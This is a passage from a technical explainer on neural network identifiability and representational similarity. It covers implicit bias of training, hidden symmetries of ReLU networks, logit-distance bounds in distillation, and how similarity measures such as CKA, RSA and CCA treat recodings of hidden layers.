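No formula describes all the optimal weights of a general nonlinear network, even one with two layers, so Braun and colleagues relied on experiments for ReLU networks. They trained their 1,024-neuron digit classifiers from small random weights, making 30 passes through 50,000 images. When they sorted 1,024 training images by digit, the similarity matrix of the trained network reflected the ten classes.

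The two-elephant picture is weaker evidence than the single elephant in the linear network, because it preserved only the predicted labels of the training images. The probabilities behind those labels, and therefore the loss, could change, as could the predicted labels of new images.

Even when the researchers used only changes that preserved the network's function, they could replace the class-based similarity matrix with one that did not reflect the task. So rearranging the hidden layer does not require the looser matching used in the elephant experiment.

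The noise tests on these classifiers also fit the linear theory. Input noise did extra harm only after changes in unused input directions, and weight noise did extra harm only after changes that enlarged or rescaled the hidden layer.

The linear formula may also explain why duplication did less damage than the other changes. Suppose the hidden-state term and the readout term both start at 1, for a total of 2. Duplicating every neuron and halving the outgoing weights doubles the hidden-state term and halves the readout term, so the total rises to 2.5. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing ones by 10 raises the total to 100.01.

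These tests compare trained networks with versions deliberately made larger or less balanced. They show that these changes make a ReLU network more fragile, but not that robustness to weight noise singles out one similarity matrix, as it does in linear networks.

### Which solution does training reach?

Braun and colleagues' theorems describe the solutions available to a network with two linear layers, but they do not predict which one a training method will find. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) had earlier shown, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, that gradient descent from very small random weights leads such a network close to a minimum weight-norm solution. They assumed whitened inputs and small training steps.

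In the three-weight network, the starting weights affect which solution training reaches. If e is the current error on the training example, each small step changes a in proportion to ec and c in proportion to ea, which keeps c² − a² constant. If both weights start near zero, c² and a² end up nearly equal, so training ends near a = c = 2 or a = c = −2. If training instead starts from a = 3 and c = 0, it ends near a = 3.24 and c = 1.23. The output is still correct, but the hidden state is about 13 instead of 8.

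Saxe and colleagues tested this with four networks that learned seven properties of four items. Two networks started from very small weights and two from weights about 5,000 times as large. Individual hidden units differed within each pair. The two networks with small starting weights had nearly identical similarity matrices, but the two with large starting weights had different ones, even though they had also learned the same function.

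They also proved that, with whitened inputs and minimum weight-norm weights, the similarity matrix of the outputs is the square of the hidden layer's. In their task every item has three properties: one that all four items share, one that it shares with a single partner, and one of its own. An item's outputs therefore have a similarity of 3 with themselves, 2 with the partner's and 1 with those of the other two items. The square root of that matrix gives hidden similarities of 1.59, 0.59 and 0.23, apart from an overall scale. Someone who knew both the outputs and that the weights were as small as possible could work out the hidden similarity matrix without looking inside the network, but could not do so from the outputs alone.

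Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one or a few examples at a time. This makes the updates noisy, and Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study the effect of that noise in linear networks. They approximate it with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient, the list of derivatives that determines each update. In a two-layer linear network, the gradient for the second layer grows with the hidden states, and the gradient for the first layer grows with the readout weights. These two quantities also amplify weight noise. If the targets contain equal random noise in every output, the penalty selects the same hidden layer, up to rotation, as robustness to equal noise in all the weights.

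Ziyin and Chuang prove that the effect extends to deeper linear networks. Two networks that minimise the penalised loss have the same similarity matrix in every hidden layer, up to scale, even if they differ in width and depth. The result does not hold if developers add a penalty on the weights, or if the steps are so small that the noise disappears. The proof also concerns the minimum of an approximate loss, and does not show that SGD reaches that minimum. Even for linear networks, the hidden layer depends on the training method. Small initial weights and tiny steps favour the minimum weight-norm solutions, while noisy updates favour the minimum representation-norm pattern. The two have different similarity matrices unless the inputs are whitened.

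For ReLU networks, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, prove a comparable result for one simple task. A network without biases must learn a linear function of random inputs, such as y = x_1. Two neurons can do this in only one way, apart from rescaling and reordering:

x_1 = ReLU(x_1) − ReLU(−x_1)

With four neurons there are infinitely many other ways, including

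x_1 = ½[ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − ReLU(−x_1 − x_2) + ReLU(x_1 − x_2) − ReLU(x_2 − x_1)]

Here the hidden layer also responds to x_2, and the output cancels the response. The error is zero on every example, so training would never move these weights. But Tsikouras and colleagues prove that SGD started from sufficiently small weights will, with high probability, bring every neuron close to the direction of x_1 or its opposite. These directions also allow the smallest total squared weights.

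The initial weights still affect how much each neuron contributes. In 60 simulated runs with 4, 16 or 64 neurons, the researchers predicted each neuron's share from its initial weights, and the logarithms of the predicted and actual shares had a correlation of at least 0.948 at every width. Differences in these shares barely affect the similarity matrix, because the squared incoming weights of the neurons pointing in each direction add up to nearly the same total in every run. The proof requires small initial weights and a linear target. Tsikouras and colleagues leave larger initial weights and more complicated targets as open problems.

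## Would closer agreement in the outputs fix the hidden layers?

Some networks are identifiable, which means that their outputs determine their weights, apart from a stated list of changes that don't affect the outputs. For example, if we knew exactly what a typical tanh network returns for every input, we could in principle work out how many layers it has, how many neurons each layer has, and every weight and bias, apart from the order of the neurons and some signs.

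This is the best objection to the claim that a network's outputs don't determine its internal computation. But the theorems behind it exclude some networks, including those with idle or duplicate neurons. They also assume that two networks' outputs match exactly, and the outputs of separately trained networks match only approximately.

### Tanh networks

Fefferman and Markel proved the result in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993) for networks with any number of layers that apply tanh(z/2) at every neuron. They consider two networks that have the same outputs for all inputs and that both meet three conditions:

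- No bias is zero, and no two biases in the same layer have the same absolute value.
- No weight is zero.
- The ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron is never a fraction of whole numbers with a small denominator. ("Small" means up to a limit of at least 100, which rises with the width of the layer.)

The two networks must then have the same number of layers and the same number of neurons in each, and we can turn one into the other by reordering hidden neurons and flipping signs. A sign flip changes the sign of a hidden neuron's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights. It doesn't affect the output because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

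Weights and biases drawn at random from a continuous range meet the conditions with probability 1. An idle neuron violates them because its outgoing weights are zero, and a duplicate neuron violates them because it has the same bias as the original. Rescaling does not work in a tanh network because doubling the input of tanh does not double its output.

For the proof, Fefferman and Markel extend the network's function from real inputs to complex ones. The function tanh(z/2) becomes infinite when z is an odd multiple of πi. With a single input t, a first-layer neuron with weight w and bias θ therefore becomes infinite at

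t = ((2m + 1)πi − θ)/w

for every whole number m. These points lie on a vertical line at −θ/w, and neighbouring points are 2π/|w| apart. Suppose we find the line at −0.5 and the points π apart. Then |w| is 2 and θ/w is 0.5, so the weight and bias are either 2 and 1 or −2 and −1. The remaining ambiguity is the sign flip.

Near each of these points, the signal entering the second layer grows without limit and passes close to infinitely many odd multiples of πi. The second-layer neurons therefore become infinite at infinitely many points crowded around each first-layer point. A third layer adds points crowded around those. The number of levels of crowding gives the number of layers, and the spacing at each level gives the weights. The condition on ratios is there because two evenly spaced sequences can merge into one, as the odd and even numbers together form the whole numbers.

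For networks with one hidden layer, Fefferman and Markel credit Sussmann, and Albertini and Sontag, with sharp uniqueness theorems. Sussmann's 1992 theorem covers minimal networks, which have no more hidden neurons than their function requires. In *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (2020), Vlačić and Bölcskei settled the uniqueness question for tanh networks in full generality, including networks with shortcuts between layers. Fefferman had left this problem open.

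Vlačić and Bölcskei also show how much depends on the nonlinear function. The clipped ReLU, ρ(t), equals t between 0 and 1, stays at 0 below that range and stays at 1 above it. It satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1)

so we can replace any neuron with two others, replace one of those with two more, and continue indefinitely. Every step gives a different network with the same function.

### Why ReLU networks are harder

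A ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, where some neuron switches on or off. In the two-neuron example from the beginning, a = ReLU(−2x_1 + x_2 + 1), so the outputs have a crease along the line −2x_1 + x_2 + 1 = 0. The line's position determines the neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. Crossing the line changes the gradient of the first output by (−4, 2) and that of the second by (2, −1), which determines the outgoing weights once we choose the factor.

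Rolnick and Kording (2020) used this idea to build a practical method for recovering weights. The method queries the network to find the creases, then uses their arrangement to reconstruct the neurons that produce them. It can only recover neurons whose switching affects the output.

Some neurons leave no such trace. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden layers:

a = ReLU(x_1)  
b = ReLU(x_2)  
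c = ReLU(a − b − 2)

and let c be the output. Neuron a switches on at x_1 = 0, but c is still off there and stays off at least until x_1 reaches 2. We can therefore move a's switching point without affecting the output, by adding t to a's bias and subtracting t from c's. This works for any t from −2 upwards. The table shows the network with t = 1, along with another version that computes the same function.

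| Version | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | (a, b) for the input (5, 1) | (a, b) for the input (−0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ReLU(x_1), ReLU(x_2) | ReLU(a − b − 2) | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Shifted | ReLU(x_1 + 1), ReLU(x_2) | ReLU(a − b − 3) | (6, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Flipped | ReLU(x_1 − x_2), ReLU(−x_2) | ReLU(a − b − 2) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |

All three versions output 2 for the first input and 0 for the second. The shifted version is not a recoding of the original. In the original, the inputs (−0.5, 1) and (−0.8, 1) both give the hidden state (0, 1), while in the shifted version they give (0.5, 1) and (0.2, 1), so no function of the original hidden state can produce the shifted one.

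Function-preserving changes like these, which go beyond reordering and rescaling, are called hidden symmetries. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023), Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick found that when every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, there are whole regions of weight settings where the function determines the weights, apart from reordering and rescaling, within a suitable class of networks. For other weight settings, the function may leave more of the weights undetermined.

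Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, work out all the weights that give the same function for one family of networks. These have two hidden layers, and the first hidden layer has at least two neurons but no more neurons than there are inputs. Leaving aside exceptional weights, such as those that happen to cancel, the function fails to determine the weights exactly when the second hidden layer has one of these sign patterns:

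1. Some neuron has a negative bias and only negative incoming weights. The first layer's activities are never negative, so this neuron never switches on and its exact weights do not matter.
2. Some neuron has a positive bias and only positive incoming weights. It never switches off, so we can raise its bias and lower the biases after it to compensate.
3. All the weights from one particular first-layer neuron are positive, and all the other weights and biases are negative. The second layer then hides that neuron's switching point, as in the example.

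The flipped version in the table exists only because the second hidden layer has a single neuron. With two or more neurons in that layer, a hidden switching point can still shift, but its direction is fixed.

How common these patterns are depends on the widths of the layers. If the hidden layers have n_1 and n_2 neurons, Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that the identifiable share of all weight settings within a given distance of zero lies between

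1 − n_2·2^(−n_1) − n_1·2^(−n_1·n_2)  and  (1 − 2^(−(n_1+1)))^(n_2).

With ten neurons in each layer, the share is between 99.0% and 99.5%. With three neurons followed by 100, it is at most 0.16%, because each of the 100 neurons has only three incoming weights, and for some neurons those weights will almost certainly all have the same sign. Every weight setting counts equally in these figures, but training may favour some over others.

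The characterisation also gives a fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks of this kind compute the same function, which is hard for ReLU networks in general. Deeper networks are more difficult. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that a network with three hidden layers can fail to be identifiable even when each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own, so checking a deep network two layers at a time cannot establish that the whole network is identifiable.

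### From exact agreement to near agreement

All these theorems require the function itself, not just its values at the training examples. Agreement within a small error on every input is not enough either. Suppose a tanh network has a hidden neuron that feeds a linear output with weight 0.000001. Because this weight is not zero, the exact function still determines the neuron's incoming weights. But the neuron's activity always lies between −1 and 1, so replacing its incoming weights with any others changes the output by at most 0.000002.

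This example affects one neuron that contributes almost nothing to the output. Near agreement might still fix the parts of a hidden layer that the output depends on. The final hidden layer is the best place to test this, because an exact theorem about it covers most language models.

### What equal probabilities determine

Language models and many classifiers compute their probabilities from the final hidden state in the same way. Write f(x) for the final hidden state, a list of M numbers, and g(y) for a list of M weights belonging to label y, its output vector. The score for the label is the dot product f(x)·g(y), the sum of the products of matching entries, and the probability is

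p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all the labels y′. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens.

Suppose two such models have final hidden states of the same length M and assign equal probabilities to every label for every input. The linear identifiability theorem, which Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) and others proved in several versions, then gives

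f(x) = A f′(x)

for every x, where A is a single invertible matrix. The output vectors, measured relative to that of a reference label, differ by the matching inverse transformation.

The theorem requires at least one of the models to meet a diversity condition. The differences between the reference label's output vector and the other labels' output vectors must include M independent directions, and the final hidden states must also vary in M independent directions. An idle neuron in the final hidden layer violates the requirement on output vectors, and a duplicate neuron violates the requirement on hidden states.

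Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give a short proof. Dividing one label's probability by that of the reference label y_0 removes the sum in the denominator, so

log p(y|x) − log p(y_0|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y_0)).

With M suitable labels, this gives M linear equations for the M numbers in f(x), and diversity guarantees exactly one solution. Suppose M = 2 and three labels have the output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the probabilities for some input are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final hidden state must be (log 0.6, log 0.4), or about (−0.51, −0.92). If a second model has (2, 0) in place of (1, 0) and gives the same probabilities, its final hidden state must be about (−0.26, −0.92). The matrix A that maps the second model's state to the first's doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second unchanged.

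This is a strong constraint, but it still allows A to stretch some directions more than others, so it does not fix the similarity matrix. The constraint also holds only if there are more labels than numbers in the final hidden state. GPT-2, an early language model, meets this condition because its labels are about 50,000 tokens and its final hidden state has far fewer numbers. An ordinary classifier with ten labels and hundreds of neurons in its final hidden layer cannot meet it, because ten output vectors give only nine independent differences.

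The theorem does not cover earlier layers. It treats f as a single function from inputs to final hidden states, however many layers compute it, so it can apply to two models with different depths and architectures. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

### A vanishing KL divergence with different hidden states

The proof relies on logarithms of probability ratios, which can change a lot when the probabilities barely change. In the three-label example, suppose a model gives the second and third labels a probability of one in a million each. Its final hidden state is about (−13.8, −13.8). If the third probability falls to one in a billion, the hidden state becomes (−13.8, −20.7), yet the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is only 0.000006. KL divergence weights each change in log-probability by the label's probability,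 so it gives almost no weight to unlikely labels.

Nielsen and colleagues use this to construct pairs of models whose KL divergence is as small as we like while their final hidden states are far from any linear relation. The construction has four steps:

1. Give every label an output vector of the same length ρ, each in its own direction. Give each input a final hidden state that points closer to its own label's vector than to any other, at an angle of less than 90°.
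2. Make a second model by reassigning the output vectors among the labels.
3. Move each hidden state along with its label's vector, keeping its length and its angle to that vector.
4. Increase ρ in both models, leaving the hidden states where they are.

A version with M = 2 and four labels is easy to check by hand. In the first model, the output vectors of labels 1 to 4 point east, north, west and south. The second model swaps the vectors of labels 3 and 4, so label 3 points south and label 4 points west. For simplicity, each label has one input, whose hidden state has length 1 and points the same way as the label's vector.

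No linear map can turn the first model's hidden states into the second's. The inputs for labels 1 and 2 have the same hidden states in both models, one pointing east and the other north, and a linear map of the plane that leaves both unchanged must leave every point unchanged. But the hidden state for label 3 points west in the first model and south in the second. Nielsen and colleagues show that, with more inputs, no continuous map works either, even a curved one. Two hidden states can be very close together on opposite sides of the boundary between north and west, and the swap leaves one in place and moves the other a quarter turn away.

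Now consider the input for label 1. The first model gives the four labels scores of ρ, 0, −ρ and 0, and the second gives them ρ, 0, 0 and −ρ. The correct label's score is the same in both, so its probability is the same, and so is the loss. Only the unlikely labels 3 and 4 have traded places. The KL divergence works out as

ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ))

and the other three inputs give the same value. At ρ = 3, the correct label has a probability of 0.91 and the KL divergence is 0.13. At ρ = 12, these become 0.99999 and 0.00007. The scores of the unlikely labels meanwhile move further apart, because they differ by ρ.

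Nielsen and colleagues simulated the construction with output vectors spaced evenly around a circle. They compared the hidden states using the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible linear map relates two sets of hidden states and 0 when the sets have no linear relation. The last column of the table gives a distance they designed to replace KL divergence for comparing the models' probabilities.

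| Length ρ of the output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.3169 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.3178 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1.3175 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The hidden states remain unrelated while the KL divergence falls almost ten-thousandfold. In the four-label example, the mean canonical correlation is 0.5 at every ρ because swapping two labels preserves one of the two directions.

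In the same construction, if every input has a single correct label, both models' training losses approach zero as ρ grows. Training to near-zero loss therefore does not determine the final hidden layer, even up to a linear map.

### Two image classifiers with similar losses

To see whether anything like this happens in training, Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels such as "truck" and "horse". They used ResNet18, a standard image network, but reduced its final hidden state to two numbers so they could plot it and meet the diversity condition.

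Images with the same label formed clusters. The truck and automobile clusters were neighbours in every run, but other neighbours changed. In one network, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. The rearrangement resembles the swap in the construction.

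This pair is good evidence that networks with similar losses can have different final hidden layers. But the two networks' output probabilities were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, almost as large as the loss. Representing ten labels in only two dimensions may also make rearrangements more likely, because a cluster on a circle has only two neighbours.

### Distances that do limit the difference

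To get a guarantee, one has to compare log-probabilities without discounting the unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues' log-likelihood variance distance does this. For a label y, let s(y) be the standard deviation, across inputs, of log p(y|x) − log p(y_0|x). The main part of the distance is the standard deviation, again across inputs, of

log p(y|x)/s(y) − log p′(y|x)/s′(y)

where p′ and s′ belong to the second model. The calculation also covers the reference label, and then repeats with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged. The distance is the largest value that results. Two further terms compare the scaling factors themselves, so that the distance is zero only when the models' probabilities are equal, but the researchers gave these terms very little weight in their experiments.

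If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the final hidden states is at most 2Mε. Nielsen and colleagues calculate this dissimilarity on a scale from 0 to 1, after using each model's output vectors to put its hidden states into comparable coordinates. The guarantee requires some conditions similar to diversity, but the probabilities don't have to be exactly equal.

In practice the guarantee is weak. Dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for two-dimensional hidden states and 0.0005 for hidden states of 1,000 numbers. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, which gives an uninformative bound of 6.2. Nielsen and colleagues note that the measured dissimilarity grows more slowly than the bound, and they expect that a tighter bound exists.

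They also tested whether wider networks become more alike. The networks labeled points on a plane by which slice of a circle they fell in, with opposite slices sharing a label. For each of several widths from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, they trained 20 networks from different random starting weights and kept those above 90% accuracy. The final hidden state had two numbers at every width. As width increased, the distance between the networks' probabilities shrank on average and varied less, and their final hidden states became more similar.

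The experiment suggests that wider networks are less likely to end up in the arrangements that the construction relies on, at least on a simple task. But because the probabilities and the hidden states converged together, it does not show that width makes the hidden states more alike when the outputs match equally well. Determining whether large models in general converge on similar hidden states would require evidence from many more kinds of network.

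### Copying a network's scores

In a follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues study a simpler distance. They subtract the average from each model's scores (logits) for an input, so that the scores add up to zero, and take the root-mean-square distance between the two models' lists of scores. In the four-label example, this distance is ρ√2, so it rises from 4.2 to 17 as ρ goes from 3 to 12, while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

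If d is the logit distance, they prove that the mean canonical correlation between the final hidden states is at least

1 − d²/(Mμ)

where μ is the variance of one model's scores in the least variable of the M directions that they use. A given error in the scores therefore matters more if some direction in the hidden layer has only a slight effect on them.

KL divergence can limit the logit distance too, but only if no probability in either model ever falls below some minimum τ. In that case

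d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

If τ is one in a million, the factor in front is about 760 million, so guaranteeing a logit distance below 1 would require a KL divergence of around one billionth. The researchers show that a better proof could not remove most of this dependence on τ. The requirement is this strict mainly because KL divergence depends so little on unlikely labels.

They tested the difference on distillation, a common technique in which a student network learns to copy a teacher network's outputs. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher, and others minimised the squared logit distance. The table gives averages over 25 students of each kind, five for each of five teachers.

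| Dataset | What the students minimised | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 7 labels | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.58 |
| Synthetic points, 7 labels | Squared logit distance | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 100 labels | KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 100 labels | Squared logit distance | 0.493 | 0.763 |
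| SUB bird images, 33 labels | KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| SUB bird images, 33 labels | Squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The two kinds of student have nearly the same label accuracy, although their final hidden layers are very different. The researchers also checked what information the hidden layers held about the bird images, each of which shows a bird with one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The teachers had learned to represent the attribute as well as the label, and a linear classifier could predict the attribute from their final hidden states with an accuracy of 0.92. For students that minimised KL divergence, the classifier's accuracy was 0.06, compared with 0.03 for random guessing, even though these students labelled the birds slightly better than their teachers did. For students that minimised squared logit distance, it was 0.72.

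On the synthetic points and the bird images, the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from their teachers than the students trained to minimise that divergence. So some of the gap may come from how well each kind of training worked, and not only from what KL divergence leaves unconstrained. Checking only label accuracy would not have revealed either problem.

A student that has to match the teacher's logits can also learn noise along with the structure, because the scores for very unlikely labels may be mostly noise. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models, which have enough labels for the theory to apply but assign tiny probabilities to most of them.

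## Which internal differences are more than a change of coordinates?

To compare the insides of two networks, we have to decide which differences to ignore. Almost all researchers ignore the order of the neurons, but they disagree about most other recodings. This decision can determine the result. Networks 1 and 2 compute the same function, yet common similarity scores for their hidden layers range from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (a perfect match).

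### What each measure ignores

Klabunde and colleagues arrange the recodings that researchers treat as harmless in a hierarchy. Reordering neurons is a special case of rotating the hidden states (counting reflections as rotations). Rotation and uniform scaling, which multiplies every hidden number by the same factor, are both special cases of invertible linear recoding. Some measures also ignore shifts, which add the same list of numbers to every hidden state.

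Raw distance compares hidden states number by number and includes every difference. The Procrustes distance rotates one network's hidden states to fit the other's as closely as possible before comparing them.

Two popular methods instead compare the relations between inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between hidden states for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two lists, often by rank. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the average hidden state and computes a similarity matrix for each network. Its score is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025). Rotation changes neither straight-line distances nor dot products, so *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) counts both methods as ignoring rotation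 when they rely on those quantities. RSA can also compare hidden states by their correlation, in which case rotation can change the score.

Linear regression predicts one network's hidden states from the other's, and R² is the share of the variance that the prediction explains. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations across all pairs.

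The table shows how the linear versions of Networks 1 and 2 compare on these measures, using the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). It also compares Network 1 with a copy in which we rotated the hidden states by a quarter turn and adjusted the next layer to undo the rotation. All three networks compute the same function. A perfect match is 0 for the two distances and 1 for the other measures.

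| Measure | Recodings it ignores | Network 1 and its rotated copy | Networks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance (root mean square) | None | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Procrustes distance (root mean square) | Rotation | 0 | 6.4 |
| RSA (straight-line distances, rank correlation) | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 1 | 0 |
| CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 1 | 0.71 |
| Linear regression (R²) | Any invertible linear recoding of the predicting layer; rotation, uniform scaling and shifts of the predicted layer | 1 | 1 |
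| CCA | Any invertible linear recoding, shifts | 1 | 1 |

RSA and CKA ignore the same recodings here but give different scores for Networks 1 and 2. In Network 1, the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are as far apart as (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no other pair is farther apart. Network 2 stretches the first coordinate and shrinks the second, which makes one of these pairs the farthest apart and the other the closest. RSA's rank correlation between the two networks' distances is therefore exactly zero. CKA's score is higher because CKA gives more weight to large entries in the similarity matrix, and the stretched coordinate still matches well.

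Regression is asymmetric because it can undo any linear recoding of the layer it predicts from, but not of the layer it predicts. Stretching one coordinate of the predicted layer makes errors in that coordinate count more toward R². In this example, R² stays at 1 only because there are no errors.

### Too strict or too lenient

A similarity measure that ignores too few changes of coordinates will show differences between networks that differ only in how their neurons are labelled or scaled. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* tests this by rescaling individual neurons in image classifiers without changing the function. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a score rated the hidden layers as equivalent. The paper notes that ordinary CCA would have done so.

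*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that a measure that ignores both rotation and the scale of each neuron must ignore every invertible linear recoding, because any invertible matrix is equivalent to a rotation, then a separate scaling of each coordinate, then another rotation. CKA already ignores rotation, so we can't fix it by making it ignore the scale of each neuron too.

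For a ReLU layer, we can instead use a measure that counts rotations as differences and ignores only reordering and positive rescaling, because these are the linear recodings that the next layer can undo after a ReLU. Klabunde and colleagues describe a version of the Procrustes distance designed for this. It would suit Networks 1 and 2, but it would still count idle and duplicate neurons as differences.

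The usual argument for ignoring every invertible linear recoding is that a linear layer placed directly afterwards could reverse it. One objection is that these recodings affect training. As we saw earlier, the same error changes some of Network 2's weights ten times as fast as Network 1's. Another objection is that ignoring these recodings makes almost any two sets of hidden states equivalent when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs.

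The elephant's 16 hidden states form an invertible matrix H. If another network's hidden states for the same items form an invertible matrix H′, then H′ = (H′H⁻¹)H, so the linear map H′H⁻¹ turns H into H′. A linear recoding can therefore turn the elephant into hidden states that reflect the hierarchy of living things, or into those of a network trained on an unrelated task. All of these would match perfectly under CCA.

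If we also ignore differences that a nonlinear invertible map can remove, there is almost nothing left to compare. When a layer maps each input to a different hidden state, the input can be recovered from that state. An invertible map therefore exists between the layer's hidden states and those of any other layer with this property, even one in an untrained network.

A measure that ignores every function-preserving change cannot detect internal differences between networks that compute the same function, because any two such networks are related by a function-preserving change. The "knowledge matrix" in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* has this limitation. For a ReLU network, it consists of the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, each multiplied by the corresponding input value, and a column for the biases. Its size doesn't depend on the hidden layers, which makes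 it convenient for comparing different architectures. At almost every input, however, it is the same for any two networks that compute the same function near that input.

A useful comparison of internals must therefore count some function-preserving changes as differences and ignore others. All of these changes leave the outputs the same, so which ones should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. The scaling in Network 2 matters for predicting the effect of equal noise in every hidden unit, but not for determining what information a layer carries.

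### Layer Jacobians in new coordinates

The same issue arises when we compare derivatives. Suppose we write each hidden state in new coordinates, h_l′ = Q_l h_l. A nudge v′ in the new coordinates is Q_l⁻¹v′ in the old ones. The layer turns this into J_l Q_l⁻¹v′, and multiplying by Q_(l+1) expresses the result in the next layer's new coordinates. The layer Jacobian is therefore

J_l′ = Q_(l+1) J_l Q_l⁻¹

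This is the formula we found earlier for linear networks, but the derivation doesn't require linear layers. If the recoding itself is nonlinear, the formula still holds at each input, with Q_l as the matrix of the recoding's derivatives at that point.

A Jacobian's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so they don't change the singular values, but other recodings generally do. The first layer has singular values of 1 and 1 in Network 1, and 10 and 0.1 in Network 2. On Gu's reading, Network 2's first layer is sensitive and prone to lose information, but its second layer exactly reverses both effects.

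The rank of a Jacobian is the number of independent directions in which the output can change when the input changes slightly, and it equals the number of nonzero singular values. Invertible linear recodings don't change the rank, which is 2 for every layer of Networks 1 and 2. If we can freely recode both the inputs and outputs of a layer, rank is the only property that stays the same, because we can turn any matrix into any other of the same shape and rank.

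We cannot recode the input, however, so we can also ask which small changes to it leave the first layer's output the same. In the small ReLU network from the beginning, adding (0.2, −0.1) to the input (1, 0) does not change the hidden layer's output. No invertible recoding of that layer can recover the added vector, so this loss of information is more than a change of coordinates.

Even a difference in rank can be irrelevant to the output. Suppose one network stores x_1 in a single hidden neuron and outputs it, and another does the same but also stores x_2 in a second hidden neuron that does not affect the output. Their first-layer Jacobians have ranks 1 and 2, respectively.

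Gu's own distances use raw coordinates. To compute one of them, we send the same nudge through a layer before and after the network learns a new task, then divide the squared difference between the results by the squared length of the nudge. If we only swap Network 1's two hidden neurons, this distance averages 2 for the first layer instead of 0. That is less of a problem when comparing a network with its earlier version, since further training isn't designed to reorder the neurons. But if two networks were trained separately, we have no reason to expect the fifth neuron in one to correspond to the fifth neuron in the other.

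Gu also measures the length of a hidden trajectory by adding up the distances between successive hidden states. Rotating every layer in the same way preserves this length, but rotating only one layer can change it. The measure therefore requires different layers to share a coordinate system.

### Similarity scores and the kind of solution

Braun and colleagues tested whether linear regression and RSA can reveal that two networks compute the same function. They took random walks through the least-squares, minimum weight-norm and minimum representation-norm solutions for linear networks. Along these walks, they compared the hidden layers of networks that computed the same function, and did the same for networks that computed different functions.

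Across ten walks, regression scores were slightly higher on average when the functions matched, but the kind of solution mattered more. When the functions differed, least-squares networks were the best at predicting other networks' hidden states and minimum weight-norm networks were the worst. When the functions matched, scores were lowest for predicting a least-squares network's hidden states from one of the other two kinds.

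Least-squares networks can carry information that the task doesn't need. Suppose the inputs x_1 and x_2 are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Network A's hidden state is x_1, and it outputs x_1. Network B also outputs x_1, but its hidden state is (x_1, x_2). Network C has the same hidden state as B but outputs x_2. Predicting A's hidden state from C's by regression gives an R² of 1, even though the two networks' outputs are unrelated. A and B have identical outputs, but predicting B's hidden state from A's gives an R² of only 0.5.

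RSA scores involving a least-squares network rose and fell unpredictably during the walks, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum weight-norm and minimum representation-norm networks stayed constant, because the training data fix their similarity matrices. But the match was imperfect even when the two networks computed the same function.

The simulations are illustrations, and Braun and colleagues note that the exact results depend on the task and settings. But the simulations show that a score, whether high or low, is not good evidence of whether two networks compute the same function unless we know what kind of solution each network has. In real networks, other factors such as width and depth also affect the scores.

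### Changing a hidden state and watching the output

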